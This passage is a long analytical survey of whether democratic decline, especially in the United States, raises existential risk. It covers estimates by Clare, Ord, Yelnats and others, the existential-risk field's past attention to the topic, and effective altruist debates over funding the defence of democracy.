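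More than 99% of the risk in his model comes from weapons that do not exist yet. Clare thought it more likely than not that such weapons would appear, and then compared a century with a great-power war to one without:

| Step | Without a war | With a war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the new weapons | 5% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1% to 15% | 0.5% to 25% |

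The other routes contribute very little. For example, Clare put the chance of permanent totalitarian rule after a war at one in 10,000, by multiplying a 1% chance that a totalitarian power takes over the world by a 1% chance that its rule becomes permanent.

He excluded tension without war from the calculation because he could not tell how large its effect was, or even whether it was harmful. Frightened governments may develop better defences as well as more dangerous weapons. A divided world may also try more varied policies, so countries are less likely to all make the same mistake.

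Clare found the part of the model that most resembles democratic decline too uncertain to include. Anyone who copies his method would have to estimate it, because a badly governed democracy would probably do much of its damage in peacetime, through poor decisions and failed cooperation. Even the better-studied part is very uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%, a fortyfold range. Several academics whom Clare consulted disliked his model because it left out so much, including the ways that new weapons could raise tensions.

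### The argument in four premises

Ord's examples of risk factors, quoted in the reading notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, include economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown in the international order. His examples of security factors include strong institutions for avoiding existential risk. Democratic decline would belong with the risk factors if it weakened such institutions. The argument needs four premises:

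1. An important democracy may decline substantially while the risks of catastrophe are high.
2. Its decline would weaken oversight, expertise, international cooperation or peace.
3. Those losses would leave the world less protected against nuclear, biological or AI catastrophe.
4. Other effects of the decline would not cancel out the harm.

A long forum post, *Destabilization of the United States* (Yelnats T.J., 2024), makes this argument in detail about one country. The pseudonymous author drafted it in 2022 for a competition run by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and published it in July 2024, the day after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump. Yelnats uses "destabilization" to mean mainly an authoritarian regime or a civil conflict, which would probably follow a failed attempt to seize power.

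According to the post, destabilization would distract the world from other problems, encourage China to compete for military advantage, and disrupt the American organizations that work on AI safety and biosecurity. It could also ruin the effective altruism movement's finances. Much of the money pledged to the movement came from Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Facebook's parent company, which an authoritarian government might try to cripple.

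Yelnats thinks the effect on climate change would matter most. That seems doubtful on the usual estimates. Ord guesses that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to existential risk, and American politics can change only part of that. He considers the risks from AI and engineered diseases, which the post also discusses, much larger.

### How likely the decline is

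*Destabilization of the United States* cites a 4% annual chance of a civil conflict starting. The figure comes from the political scientist Barbara Walter, who used a statistical model by the Political Instability Task Force, a research group the CIA set up. In that model, the figure applies to countries that are anocracies, meaning regimes between democracy and autocracy, and whose politics have split along ethnic lines.

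Yelnats has doubts about applying this figure to the United States. The country's score on the Polity scale briefly fell to 5 out of 10, just inside the range for anocracies, then returned to 6, and other indices still rated it a democracy. Walter has said that experts do not know why anocracy predicts conflict. It may simply indicate a weak government, which the United States does not have. Yelnats is also sceptical of the CIA's forecasting record, and relies more on an account of how polarisation could lead to violence.

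Mike Berkowitz, who runs a network of donors to pro-democracy causes, thought in 2022 that American democracy might well fail, particularly through an illegitimate election. The post also reports that he put the chance at 50% in a private conversation, over a period given as six years in one place and four to six in another. Yelnats estimates a 60% chance over ten years and considers 15% the lowest reasonable figure.

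These estimates are easier to compare as yearly rates, assuming that the danger stays constant:

| Estimate | Event | Original figure | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's figure | Civil conflict | 4% in one year | 4% |
| Berkowitz | Democracy fails | 50% in four to six years | 11% to 16% |
| Yelnats | Destabilization | 60% in ten years | 9% |
| Yelnats's minimum | Destabilization | 15% in ten years | 1.6% |

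The longer Berkowitz period runs to 2028. If "fails" means an illegitimate election, the forecast has not come true so far, since nobody has overturned a national election result since 2022. Scholars who already call the country competitive authoritarian could say the forecast has come true. It is weak evidence in any case, because it was a private remark with two deadlines and no exact definition of "fails".

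Historical estimates are far lower. Full breakdown is very rare in rich democracies, and Przeworski calculated its annual chance in the United States as one in 1.8 million. Yelnats replies that the country came close to disaster on 6 January 2021, when a crowd trying to keep Trump in power stormed the Capitol. At one point the vice-president was about 40 feet away from part of the crowd, and a police officer led others away from the Senate chamber. Yelnats thinks that if the day had happened a hundred times, several would have ended in a failed coup and probably civil conflict. Learning from near misses is reasonable, but it is easy to imagine how each one might have gone worse and forget how it might have gone better.

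The argument does not require democracy to break down, because a weaker legislature or a purged civil service may be enough to do some harm. V-Dem has already recorded a decline of that kind in the United States. Ord warns that catastrophes which need two rare events are usually very unlikely, because two independent one-in-a-hundred events have only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of both happening. This objection applies to a coup that happens to coincide with an engineered pandemic, but it is much weaker against a decline that has already begun.

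Milder decline presumably does less harm, so the probability and the harm used in the argument have to refer to the same event. It would be a mistake to combine the high probability of a lower democracy score with the consequences of civil war.

Many democratic declines end in recovery, which reduces the danger, though perhaps by less than it seems. A country may recover its elections without getting back the experts it dismissed. Even a short decline could do lasting damage if it happened while governments were making important decisions about a new weapon or AI system.

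### What decline would weaken

Democratic decline weakens oversight almost by definition, because courts and legislatures that can restrain the executive are part of liberal democracy. Its effects on expertise, cooperation and peace are less certain. Leaders who value loyalty above all may dismiss capable officials, but a government that respects every court ruling can also dismiss them to save money. The United States left the World Health Organization after an elected president ordered it. Attributing all such decisions to democratic decline would exaggerate its effects.

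The argument is weakest on peace, at least between the largest powers, because the democratic peace (the tendency of democracies not to fight each other) never applied to America's relations with Russia or China. Democratic decline could still make war more likely in other ways, for instance if officials became afraid to tell the president that an attack would fail.

The next step in the argument is that weaker institutions give less protection against catastrophe. *Destabilization of the United States* raises the possibility that a civil conflict would leave some nuclear weapons outside the government's control. A milder decline would not do this, and would add little to the president's existing power to order a strike. For engineered pandemics, the concern is mainly that decline would weaken disease surveillance and make it harder for officials to give unwelcome warnings. Evidence from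 ordinary epidemics and famines offers some support for this, but nobody has observed how different regimes handle an attack with an engineered virus.

As applied to AI, the argument depends on the leading developers being in the United States. Yelnats thinks an authoritarian ruler would want AI to suppress opponents, might develop it recklessly and would be less inclined to listen to experts. A commenter on the post replied that whether the United States was democratic or authoritarian would make little difference in an all-out race between countries, because both kinds of government would neglect caution to stay ahead. On this view, division between countries matters more than division within them. The commenter is probably right that a race would put pressure on any government. But countries also choose how hard to race, and a legislature or a free press might discover that the rival is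 further behind than the military claims.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe effects in the other direction, from AI to democracy. AI surveillance gives governments more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them, while AI-driven media can make people less informed. AI could therefore weaken democracy, and a weaker democracy could then govern AI less well. They trace these possible causes but do not estimate the size of the overall effect.

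### Whether the effects cancel out

Democracies have created some of the dangers they are supposed to control. The United States kept its atomic bomb project secret from the public and most of Congress, built the first bombs, and dropped two on Japan. Its leading AI companies also developed under a liberal democracy. If open societies are better at inventing dangerous technology, democratic decline might slow its development. For example, a populist government could unintentionally reduce one risk by driving away foreign scientists.

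A populist may also avoid a war that a more conventional leader would join. Ord has written that Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers markedly closer to war with each other than he or others expected when he was writing *The Precipice*. He recalls many calls for a no-fly zone, which would have risked direct fighting between Russia and the United States. Some of those calls came from elected Western politicians. A leader who cared little about allies or public opinion might have found it easier to refuse them, although Joe Biden, the American president at the time, also refused them.

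The same invasion also illustrates the opposite danger, since an autocrat whom neither a parliament nor a court could stop decided to attack. A leader whose personal preferences keep a country out of one war may also start another because of them. Even so, Clare's model is a good reason not to assume that everything peaceful or democratic lowers existential risk. For example, more British and American military spending before the Second World War might have made the war more likely, but it would also have made a Nazi victory less likely.

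Yelnats acknowledges in a footnote that some people think authoritarian governments may handle certain existential risks better. That could be true of a risk that calls for rapid, unpopular restrictions, but it seems unlikely to be true of most risks, because autocrats tend to hear bad news late. Democratic decline seems more likely to raise existential risk than to lower it, but the evidence does not justify much confidence about the size of the difference.

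### A worked example

The following numbers are invented and serve only to show how the calculation works. Suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century would be 10% if democracy stayed healthy. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an important democracy declines badly, and that this would raise the total risk by a tenth, from 10% to 11%. The contribution of decline is then:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002

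That is 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500. It is about an eighth of what Ord attributes to great-power war, and four times his upper limit for all natural risks. But changing the inputs one at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Change | Baseline risk | Chance of decline | Proportional increase | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 10% | 1 in 500 |
| Lower baseline risk | 1% | 20% | 10% | 1 in 5,000 |
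| Ord's one-in-six risk | 16.7% | 20% | 10% | 1 in 300 |
| Decline very unlikely | 10% | 2% | 10% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Decline more likely than not | 10% | 60% | 10% | 1 in 167 |
| Very small effect | 10% | 20% | 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Very large effect | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1 in 100 |

The lowest values for all three inputs give one in 500,000, and the highest give one in 20, which is 25,000 times as high. Political scientists can narrow down the chance of decline, but the proportional increase is much harder to estimate because it concerns catastrophes that have never happened.

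The calculation also assumes that the decline affects risk throughout the century. If the decline lasted ten years and the risk were the same every year, the added risk would fall from one in 500 to one in 5,000. If half of the century's risk fell within those ten years, the added risk would be one in 1,000. People who expect very powerful AI soon therefore have more reason to worry about a temporary decline than people who expect it in 2090.

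Uncertainty about whether decline raises or lowers existential risk can be included in the same way. Suppose there is a 60% chance that decline raises total risk by 10% and a 40% chance that it lowers risk by 5%. The expected increase is then 4%, and the added risk falls to one in 1,250. If the possible reduction were 15%, the expected effect would be zero.

Mixing different kinds of decline can easily give a misleadingly high answer. Suppose mild decline has an 80% chance of happening and raises total risk by 1%, while a full breakdown has a 2% chance and raises it by 40%. With a 10% baseline, each contributes 0.08 percentage points. Multiplying the 80% chance of mild decline by the 40% effect of breakdown would give 3.2 points, forty times what either contributes.

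Adding up risk factors can also count the same harm twice. Suppose great-power war contributes one percentage point of risk, democratic decline contributes 0.2, and half of the harm from decline comes from making war more likely. Preventing both would remove 1.1 points, not 1.2, because preventing war would already prevent half the harm from decline. Ord makes the same point about risk factors in general, whose contributions can overlap and so add up to more than the total risk. Similarly, if the baseline already includes the risk of permanent dictatorship, adding it as a separate effect of democratic decline would count it twice.

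Published estimates of total risk may already include the effect of democratic decline. A researcher who expected American democracy to weaken would presumably have allowed for that in reaching a total of 10%. Adding the contribution of decline to that 10% would then count it twice.

### Whether such a broad factor can guide action

Ord himself called the idea of risk factors "dangerous" because almost anything people value, including education and prosperity, could plausibly make humanity safer. People who care about existential risk might then use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to do, and neglect specific dangers that few others work on. According to 80,000 Hours' interview, he thought a factor could be very large and still be a poor choice to work on, because so many things affect it that one person's work would make little difference.

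Ord's formula measures how much existential risk would fall if a factor disappeared. No donor can eliminate democratic decline, so donors need to know the effect of a small change. In the worked example, lowering the chance of decline from 20% to 19% would reduce existential risk by one in 10,000. That would be a large benefit by the field's standards, but whether any campaign or grant could achieve it is still disputed.

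The argument can be more useful when applied to a specific safeguard. If a country's pandemic defences depend on a few officials whom the president can dismiss, someone could try to protect those posts or build similar expertise elsewhere. If the safe development of AI depends on one government assessing warnings honestly, developers could send the same warnings to several governments and to independent researchers. These measures would be worth considering even if nobody could do much about democratic decline.

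## Whether the field underweighted democratic decline

Whether existential-risk researchers underweighted democratic decline depends on whether they gave it less attention than the evidence at the time called for, not on how much it seems to deserve now. Their failure to foresee the votes of 2016 doesn't prove much, since political scientists didn't foresee them either.

### Missing an event and neglecting a trend

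Suppose a researcher in early 2016 gave Donald Trump a one-in-ten chance of becoming president. Trump's victory would not have shown that the estimate was wrong, because one-in-ten events are common. But one in ten is much higher than the odds researchers gave most of the catastrophes they studied. If the researcher never asked what such a president might do with nuclear weapons or in an epidemic, they would have underweighted the risk even if Trump had lost.

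The weight democratic decline deserved depended on the year and the country. Before 2016, the good evidence of decline came from young democracies, so a researcher who had read it could reasonably have given the possible breakdown of American democracy only a paragraph.

Giving little weight to Russia's democratic decline is harder to excuse. By Diamond's or Freedom House's reckoning, Russian democracy had ended by 2005, and the evidence for this did not depend on a disputed survey of young Americans. Russia and the United States own more than 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, so researchers who considered nuclear war one of their main subjects had reason to ask how much the end of Russian democracy mattered.

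### The lists of 2008, 2015 and 2016

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk that Bostrom organised in Oxford filled in an informal survey about disasters that might happen before 2100. The survey listed eight dangers, and *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers. For human extinction, these were 5% each for superintelligent AI and for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. A nanotechnology accident, a natural pandemic and nuclear terrorism each got 0.5% or less. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

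Political decline was not on the list, but participants could add dangers of their own. Several added a totalitarian world government, and other additions included bad crisis management and mass killing by governments.

The survey could hardly have picked up worries about democracy, because participants estimated only how likely each danger was to kill a million people, a billion people or everyone. They had nowhere to record a dictatorship that left most people alive, or a political change that made nuclear war more likely. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned readers to treat the results with caution. The list of dangers is better evidence of what the organisers counted as a catastrophe than of what anyone thought about politics. In EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, published in connection with the conference, Bostrom himself ranked "despotism" high among the catastrophes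 that might come fairly soon, alongside pandemics and biological weapons.

In early 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Future of Humanity Institute researcher Stuart Armstrong came closer to the subject in *12 Risks with infinite impact*, a report for Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation. Its risks included climate change, pandemics, asteroids and AI (Common Dreams 2015). The twelfth was "future bad global governance". That risk is political, but it concerns how the whole world is governed, and does not obviously cover an elected government that takes over its own country's courts.

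The foundation's next report, by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, was out by 2 May 2016, seven weeks before the British referendum. Four of its five authors worked at the Global Priorities Project, a policy group that the Future of Humanity Institute ran jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gizmodo's summary of the report listed only non-political dangers: nuclear war and pandemics as the most likely, followed by runaway climate change, failed attempts to engineer the climate, and AI, with asteroids and supervolcanoes last.

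It was fair for the report to list supervolcanoes but not democratic decline like Hungary's under Viktor Orbán, because its threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, which a captured court could not cause. But according to its publisher, the report also set out to show how the risks affect one another and who should act on them, and it proposed measures for the international community. Democratic decline would have fitted there, as something that might make several risks worse and make governments less willing to adopt the measures.

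The Future of Humanity Institute, the larger institute in Oxford, grew by a third in 2016. Its review of that year listed its core research areas as technical AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety, and macrostrategy, the study of how present decisions affect humanity's long-term future. Democratic institutions were not a core area, though someone working on macrostrategy could have studied them.

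### The months after Trump's election

Émile Torres, a researcher in the field who later co-wrote its history with Simon Beard, made the first admission of neglect six days after the election, in an essay published with the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. Torres wrote that they and many colleagues had focused their research mainly on terrorists and other nonstate actors, and that the election had suddenly made bad governance a prominent concern. Torres predicted mostly indirect harm, above all from a president who taught the public to disregard facts and experts. They did not expect a totalitarian regime.

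Four days later, *President Trump as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Belfield, 2016) gave the fullest early account of how democratic decline might endanger humanity. Haydn Belfield had recently left the Global Priorities Project and was writing in a personal capacity. He argued that Trump would probably increase two general drivers of risk, international tension and authoritarianism, and four specific risks: nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and emerging technologies. The general drivers are close to what Toby Ord later called existential risk factors.

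Belfield gave several reasons to fear the spread of authoritarianism. Other leaders might copy Trump, and one of them, Marine Le Pen, had a reasonable chance of becoming president of France, a nuclear power. He also argued that authoritarian governments are more likely to go to war, and are worse at cooperating because they dislike sharing power and letting outsiders check that they keep their promises. They censor people who might warn of danger, as China did during the SARS epidemic. He added that a less free future would be less valuable.

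Most of this came from the familiar research on famine and the democratic peace, which barely covers democracies in decline. Belfield saw "some small risk" that Trump would subvert American democracy, but doubted that Trump wanted a dictatorship and expected Republicans, the states and the courts to resist one. He wrote that attempts to stay beyond the term limit or undermine free elections would be warning signs.

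Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, followed in December with an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He called a nuclear launch order from an erratic president "by far the most worrisome" possibility, in an extract reprinted in Haltiwanger's *'Catastrophic Risk' Expert Says Trump's Election Makes End Of World More Likely*. Baum also discussed the survival of American democracy, according to *Trump and Global Catastrophic Risk*, de Neufville's summary for the institute.

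Baum defended democracy in Quartz's *The experts agree*. He said that a capable and benevolent dictator might outperform a democracy in some ways, but that centralised power makes results vary more because so much depends on one person. Hitler, Stalin and Mao show how bad the worst results can be. Someone trying to avoid catastrophe would therefore do better with a system that produces far fewer disasters, even if its average results are slightly worse. Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute agreed in the same article that existential risk had risen since the election, but he blamed Trump's remarks about NATO and his call with Taiwan's president, and did not mention American democracy.

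In a December letter to supporters, Baum (2016) named "the possible decline of democracy in the US and other Western countries" as one of two major political issues that the election had raised. The other was the possible loss of the international order built after the Second World War. He also wrote that political science should play a greater role in the study of global catastrophic risk, which implies that its role had been too small.

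The Bulletin also sets the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. On 26 January 2017 its board moved the clock from three minutes to two and a half. The Bulletin's *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) explains that wavering public confidence in democratic institutions influenced the setting, although one person's statements historically had not. The board thought Russian interference in the election had cast doubt on American democracy and so made the world more dangerous. It reasoned that misled voters would make worse decisions about nuclear weapons and climate change.

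The board's remedies did not match this diagnosis, because none of its seven demands was about protecting courts, legislatures or elections in general. Six concerned nuclear weapons, nuclear power and the climate. In the seventh, the board asked countries to create institutions to deal with the misuse of new technologies, and cited the election as an example of such misuse.

The new interest in democracy made little difference to the next large report from Oxford. *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* came out in early 2017, written by the same team as the 2016 report plus Belfield. The political danger in its table of contents is global totalitarianism. Belfield had written about the erosion of democracy under his own name only weeks before, so the team knew the argument. They may have thought it was too speculative or too partisan for a report aimed at diplomats.

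### What Belfield changed his mind about

Belfield, by then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, revisited his claims shortly before the 2020 election. He thought most of his fears had been justified. Trump had left the nuclear agreement with Iran and two other arms agreements, and had given notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, much as Belfield had expected.

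Belfield thought he had not worried enough about democracy. He still considered a coup unlikely, but wrote that he had understated how undemocratic the American system could become without becoming a dictatorship. In 2016 he had looked for signs of one-man rule and had paid too little attention to voter suppression and other unfair rules that leave elections in place. Within months, Trump tried to overturn the election he had lost, which was one of the signs Belfield had listed in 2016. Courts and state officials stopped Trump, as Belfield had predicted.

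A reader objected that Belfield had counted only his successes. Trump had not used nuclear weapons, developed biological weapons or started a new war, no American ally had built a bomb, and Emmanuel Macron had beaten Le Pen. Belfield replied that he had claimed only that the risks would rise, and that raising the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20% is very serious even if the catastrophe never happens.

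He was right, but his reply shows how hard such claims are to test. On those figures, a term without a catastrophe would be 80% likely if Belfield was right and 90% likely if he was wrong, so the lack of a catastrophe is almost no evidence either way. His predictions about treaties and health agencies were more useful, because anyone could check them within a few years. But a president can leave a treaty without weakening democracy, so even these successes support his view of Trump more than his view of authoritarianism.

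### Ord's revision, and a different complaint

Ord's main political example of a risk factor in *The Precipice* was great-power war. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he reviewed what had changed since he finished the book. He covered climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, but did not mention democratic decline. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear weapons had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed.

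Several of the changes Ord described were political. Trump intended to let New START, the last major nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, expire, but Joe Biden's incoming administration saved it at the last minute. Covid responses became polarised along national and party lines. The World Health Organization and the main American public health agency both disappointed Ord, and he repeated a suggestion that they had lost their skills through decades of disuse. The survival of New START, an important safeguard, had depended on the result of one election, but Ord did not ask how often the field's other safeguards depended on elections too.

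By then the omission was harder to defend than it would have been in 2015. A president who had tried to stay in power after losing an election was running again in the United States, which had the second-largest nuclear arsenal and most of the leading AI companies. Still, Ord was giving a short talk about the largest risks, and the steepest measured decline in American democracy came a year later.

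Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warn in *Democratising Risk* that fear of catastrophe could be used to justify dangerous emergency measures. But they mainly criticize the field for being run by too few people, not for neglecting democratic decline.

The two complaints might be connected, since well-funded people in Oxford and San Francisco may have found it easy to take stable government for granted. But political scientists of many backgrounds, whose job was to study democracy, also thought the rich democracies were safe. So the field's narrowness is not needed to explain why it missed the danger there, though it might help explain why it was slow to respond afterwards.

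### Reasons for leaving democracy to others

The field's best defence is that political scientists were already studying democratic decline, while very few people were studying engineered pandemics or how to control advanced AI. An institute with a dozen researchers would probably have added nothing to the measurement of backsliding in Hungary.

This justifies leaving the study of democratic decline to political scientists, but someone still had to connect decline with catastrophe. Political scientists had little reason to ask whether a weaker legislature makes human extinction more likely, and existential-risk researchers were the obvious people to study that question. Belfield produced a reasonable first attempt within ten days of the election, using research that had been available for years. Since one person could do this so quickly, a shortage of staff does not explain why nobody had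 done it in the previous decade.

Researchers can also say that they study permanent losses, and that voters can usually reverse a democratic decline. Ord said at the start of his talk that he would leave aside other serious harms because they are not permanent. But he then discussed an expiring treaty and a collapse in donations for nuclear peace work because, though not permanent themselves, they change the chance of a permanent loss. That is also a reason to study democratic decline, although its effect is much harder to estimate.

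Fear of seeming partisan may best explain why the field gave democratic decline limited attention, though it is the defence researchers have been least open about. The law bars charities in Britain and the United States from campaigning for or against candidates, and an institute that advises governments needs both parties to listen. Belfield wrote in a personal capacity both times, and some of the responses he discussed involved helping one party against another. Many readers would also have taken an institute's warning about American democracy as an attack on Trump's voters.

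In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *February Newsletter* (2017), Baum criticised the new president for flouting democratic norms, but urged readers to be curious about his supporters instead of angry with them. He pointed out that many came from small towns that economic change had left behind, and suggested policies that might both help those towns and reduce catastrophic risk.

Fear of seeming partisan is also a poor reason to ignore democratic decline in other countries. A British or American institute could have studied how Russia's turn to autocracy affected nuclear risk, or how backsliding in Turkey affected NATO, without endangering its charitable status or offending many of its supporters. Researchers could have developed methods on these cases, then applied them to the United States when the evidence there became stronger.

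### How thin the engagement was

On this evidence, the field's work on democratic decline before November 2016 was thin, especially at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project. The lists of 2008 and 2016 left it out, and the nearest entries elsewhere were about despotism and world government. Torres and Baum said at the time that the field had paid too little attention to bad governance and political science. The lack of attention was mostly reasonable for the United States and Britain, but less so for Russia and the many failing young democracies. Still, it is harder to show that studying the subject would have changed researchers' conclusions than to show that they left it out.

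Parts of the field took American democracy seriously soon after Trump's victory. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Bulletin both did so in the winter of 2016–17, within three months of the election, and Belfield and Torres had written about it even sooner. It would be unfair to call the two organizations' response that winter thin, particularly since Baum's institute had very little money.

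The charge that the field underweighted democratic decline is strongest for the period from 2017 to early 2024. Researchers' own colleagues had made the argument by then, yet the 2017 report and Ord's 2024 talk show little sign of it, and most of what researchers wrote on the subject was commentary on Trump, published around American elections. The pattern continued when APLN, a network of security experts in the Asia-Pacific, published *How to Manage Existential Risk in the Age of Trump* a month after his second inauguration. Democracy was meanwhile declining gradually in dozens of countries, and researchers who studied it mainly when Trump was in the news were bound to miss most of that decline.

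The field has paid somewhat more attention to democratic decline since 2024, when 80,000 Hours added protecting democratic institutions to its advice on preventing stable totalitarianism. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and blamed a failure of leadership in increasingly nationalistic major powers. But a nationalistic leader may be a dictator, a president who is eroding democracy or a properly elected prime minister. Researchers have not yet worked out how much of the danger comes from leaders' policies and how much from the weakening of the institutions that could restrain them.

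## The dispute in effective altruism over funding the defence of democracy

Since Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, effective altruists have argued about whether to fund the defence of democracy. Most of them judge this by whether the same money might do more good elsewhere, but they reach different conclusions. A person can therefore accept that democratic decline makes catastrophe more likely and still refuse to fund democracy's defence.

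### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Scale is how much good would come from solving a problem. Neglectedness is how little money and effort already go into it, and tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring. 80,000 Hours has written the test as a multiplication:

good done per extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

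The three fractions are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness. Because they are multiplied together, a crowded problem can still rank above less crowded ones if it is large enough or easy enough to solve.

Few effective altruists doubt that democratic collapse in a country like the United States would be a large problem. One commenter on the movement's forum questioned this in 2025, arguing that nobody knows whether democracy speeds up economic growth. Another replied that people value other things besides growth, and that the actual alternative to democracy was a government that used the Justice Department to keep its opponents off the ballot, rather than a well-designed rival system.

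How neglected the defence of democracy is depends on what counts as defending it. One forum post estimated that non-partisan charities protecting American democracy receive about $70 million a year, while partisan spending exceeds $10 billion. An extra $1 million would increase the first sum by 1.4% and the second by 0.01%, a difference of more than a hundredfold. The $70 million estimate also looks too low. The American Civil Liberties Union alone raises more than that in a year, although much of its work has little to do with elections.

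Tractability is the hardest of the three criteria to judge, because nobody can count prevented coups the way a malaria charity can count surviving children.

### Giving to politicians

The simplest way to keep a dangerous candidate out of office is to help the opponent. In September 2016 Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, effective altruism's largest donors, announced $20 million in gifts to groups working to elect Hillary Clinton and other Democrats. They said they had reservations about rich people spending large sums on elections. In the announcement, they justified the gifts by how much was at stake and gave no estimate of what each dollar would achieve.

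Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, gave to both parties. In 2022 a political group he funded spent over $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist worried about pandemics, in a Democratic primary in Oregon. Flynn lost by about two to one.

Brennan (2026), in *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)*, advises Americans to give directly to candidates, mostly Democrats. Candidates pay less for advertising than outside groups do, and can spend the money as part of a single strategy. The law also limits each donor to $7,000 per candidate, half for the primary and half for the general election. Giving the maximum to everyone on Brennan's list would cost $64,000, so a billionaire such as Dustin Moskovitz could give those candidates no more than a well-paid lawyer could. Brennan concludes that billionaires cannot have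 used up the best opportunities. But millions of small donors also give to candidates, and billionaires can give outside groups as much as they like, so the limit does not show that good candidates are short of money.

Brennan admits that no one really knows what it costs to change a vote. The forum post with the $70 million figure put the historical cost of registration drives and similar work at $300 to $400 per net vote. Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election by about 230,000 votes across Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. At $350 each, those votes would have cost about $80 million. Her campaign had well over $1 billion and would surely have spent that much if it could have gained the votes that way. The average cost per vote in past programmes is a poor guide to what additional spending would achieve in an election where both sides have already spent heavily.

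### The first research, 2020 and 2021

80,000 Hours put safeguarding liberal democracy on a long list of possible priorities in June 2020. Two years later it still rated the subject a "potential highest priority", according to the EA Forum's topic page *Safeguarding liberal democracy*. The charity's own short entry of the same name now carries the label "sometimes recommended".

The entry argues that authoritarian rule may make great-power war and stagnation more likely, and that a government answerable to its people is more likely to develop AI safely. It also gives the opposite case, that an authoritarian government faces less commercial pressure and might find it easier to shut down a dangerous project. 80,000 Hours suggests voting reform and election security as relatively neglected work, but is unsure what would help most and does not estimate their cost-effectiveness.

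The charity interviewed Mike Berkowitz, who advised pro-democracy donors and later gave American democracy even odds of failing, about what people could do. *Mike Berkowitz on keeping the U.S. a liberal democratic country* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) lists his three priorities as political reform, local journalism and less hatred between the parties. He wanted automatic voter registration, more voting by post, and an end to politicians drawing their own districts. He also wanted to turn customs into laws, pointing out that in 2020 many Republicans broke with custom for Trump, but the officials Trump needed to break the law refused.

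Berkowitz's best example of reform was Alaska, which had replaced party primaries with an open primary that sends four candidates to a ranked-choice general election. Lisa Murkowski, an Alaskan Republican, was then among the first senators in her party to turn against Trump after the attack on the Capitol. The new rules may have freed her to do it, but she had already won without her party's nomination in 2010, when she lost the primary and ran as a write-in candidate.

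Tom Barnes and Marie Buhl studied the question more systematically in July 2021, as interns at the research group Rethink Priorities. They split liberal democracy into seven features: competitive elections, inclusion, participation, responsiveness to voters, accuracy in reflecting what voters want, liberal rights, and voters' competence. They asked how each would affect goals such as avoiding great-power war, preventing authoritarian rule and keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading.

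The effects often conflicted. Making leaders more responsive reduces the danger of war only if voters are more peaceful than their leaders. Free speech helps people resist a would-be dictator but also helps them publish instructions for making a virus. A commenter objected that democracies already handle such conflicts with narrow laws, so a donor should ask about a particular restriction rather than freedom in general. Barnes and Buhl called the framework a three-week starter project. A donor can use it to decide which questions to ask about a grant, but it does not rank grants.

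### Charity evaluators for democracy

Effective altruists first became known for ranking charities, and some have tried to do the same for groups that defend democracy. Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform, opened a "Defending Democracy" fund in February 2024. Its grantees, all in Germany, included the investigative newsroom Correctiv and HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse. The fund relied on expert judgement, according to a forum discussion under *How To Safeguard Democracy*, a February 2026 guide for effective altruists.

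A more ambitious evaluator, Power for Democracies, grew out of the same circle. An early job advertisement, *We are hiring the knowledge and research team*, names the founders as Markus Beeko, then head of Amnesty International in Germany, and two philanthropic advisers with ties to Effektiv Spenden. The evaluator's research director describes its first project in Sekar's *What I Learned Trying to Find the Most Effective Democracy Charities*.

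The researchers scored countries on importance, threat, tractability and opportunity, and chose Hungary, Turkey, Italy, Indonesia, Poland, Argentina and the United States. Separately, they reviewed the evidence on about 35 tactics. They interviewed around five experts per country and worked out how the best tactics might counter particular threats. Two researchers then scored each promising organisation independently and checked its references with earlier funders. The process took nine months.

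The first recommendations were the Media and Law Studies Association in Turkey, the Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales in Argentina, and Freedom2Vote in the United States. The first two do legal work, one of the better-supported tactics. Sekar reports reasonable evidence for nonviolent resistance, lawsuits chosen to set a precedent, and campaigns for legal reform, and weaker evidence for training journalists. Many studies of other tactics measure only whether people's attitudes changed shortly afterwards. Sekar does not estimate what a donation achieves per dollar, and says the evaluators do not yet know how much they improve on a donor's own judgement.

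Freedom2Vote tries to raise turnout. A commenter pointed out that some of Trump's strongest support came from people who seldom vote, so higher turnout might help the politician many donors wanted to stop. Higher turnout may be good for democracy whoever wins, but raising it is a different aim from countering authoritarianism.

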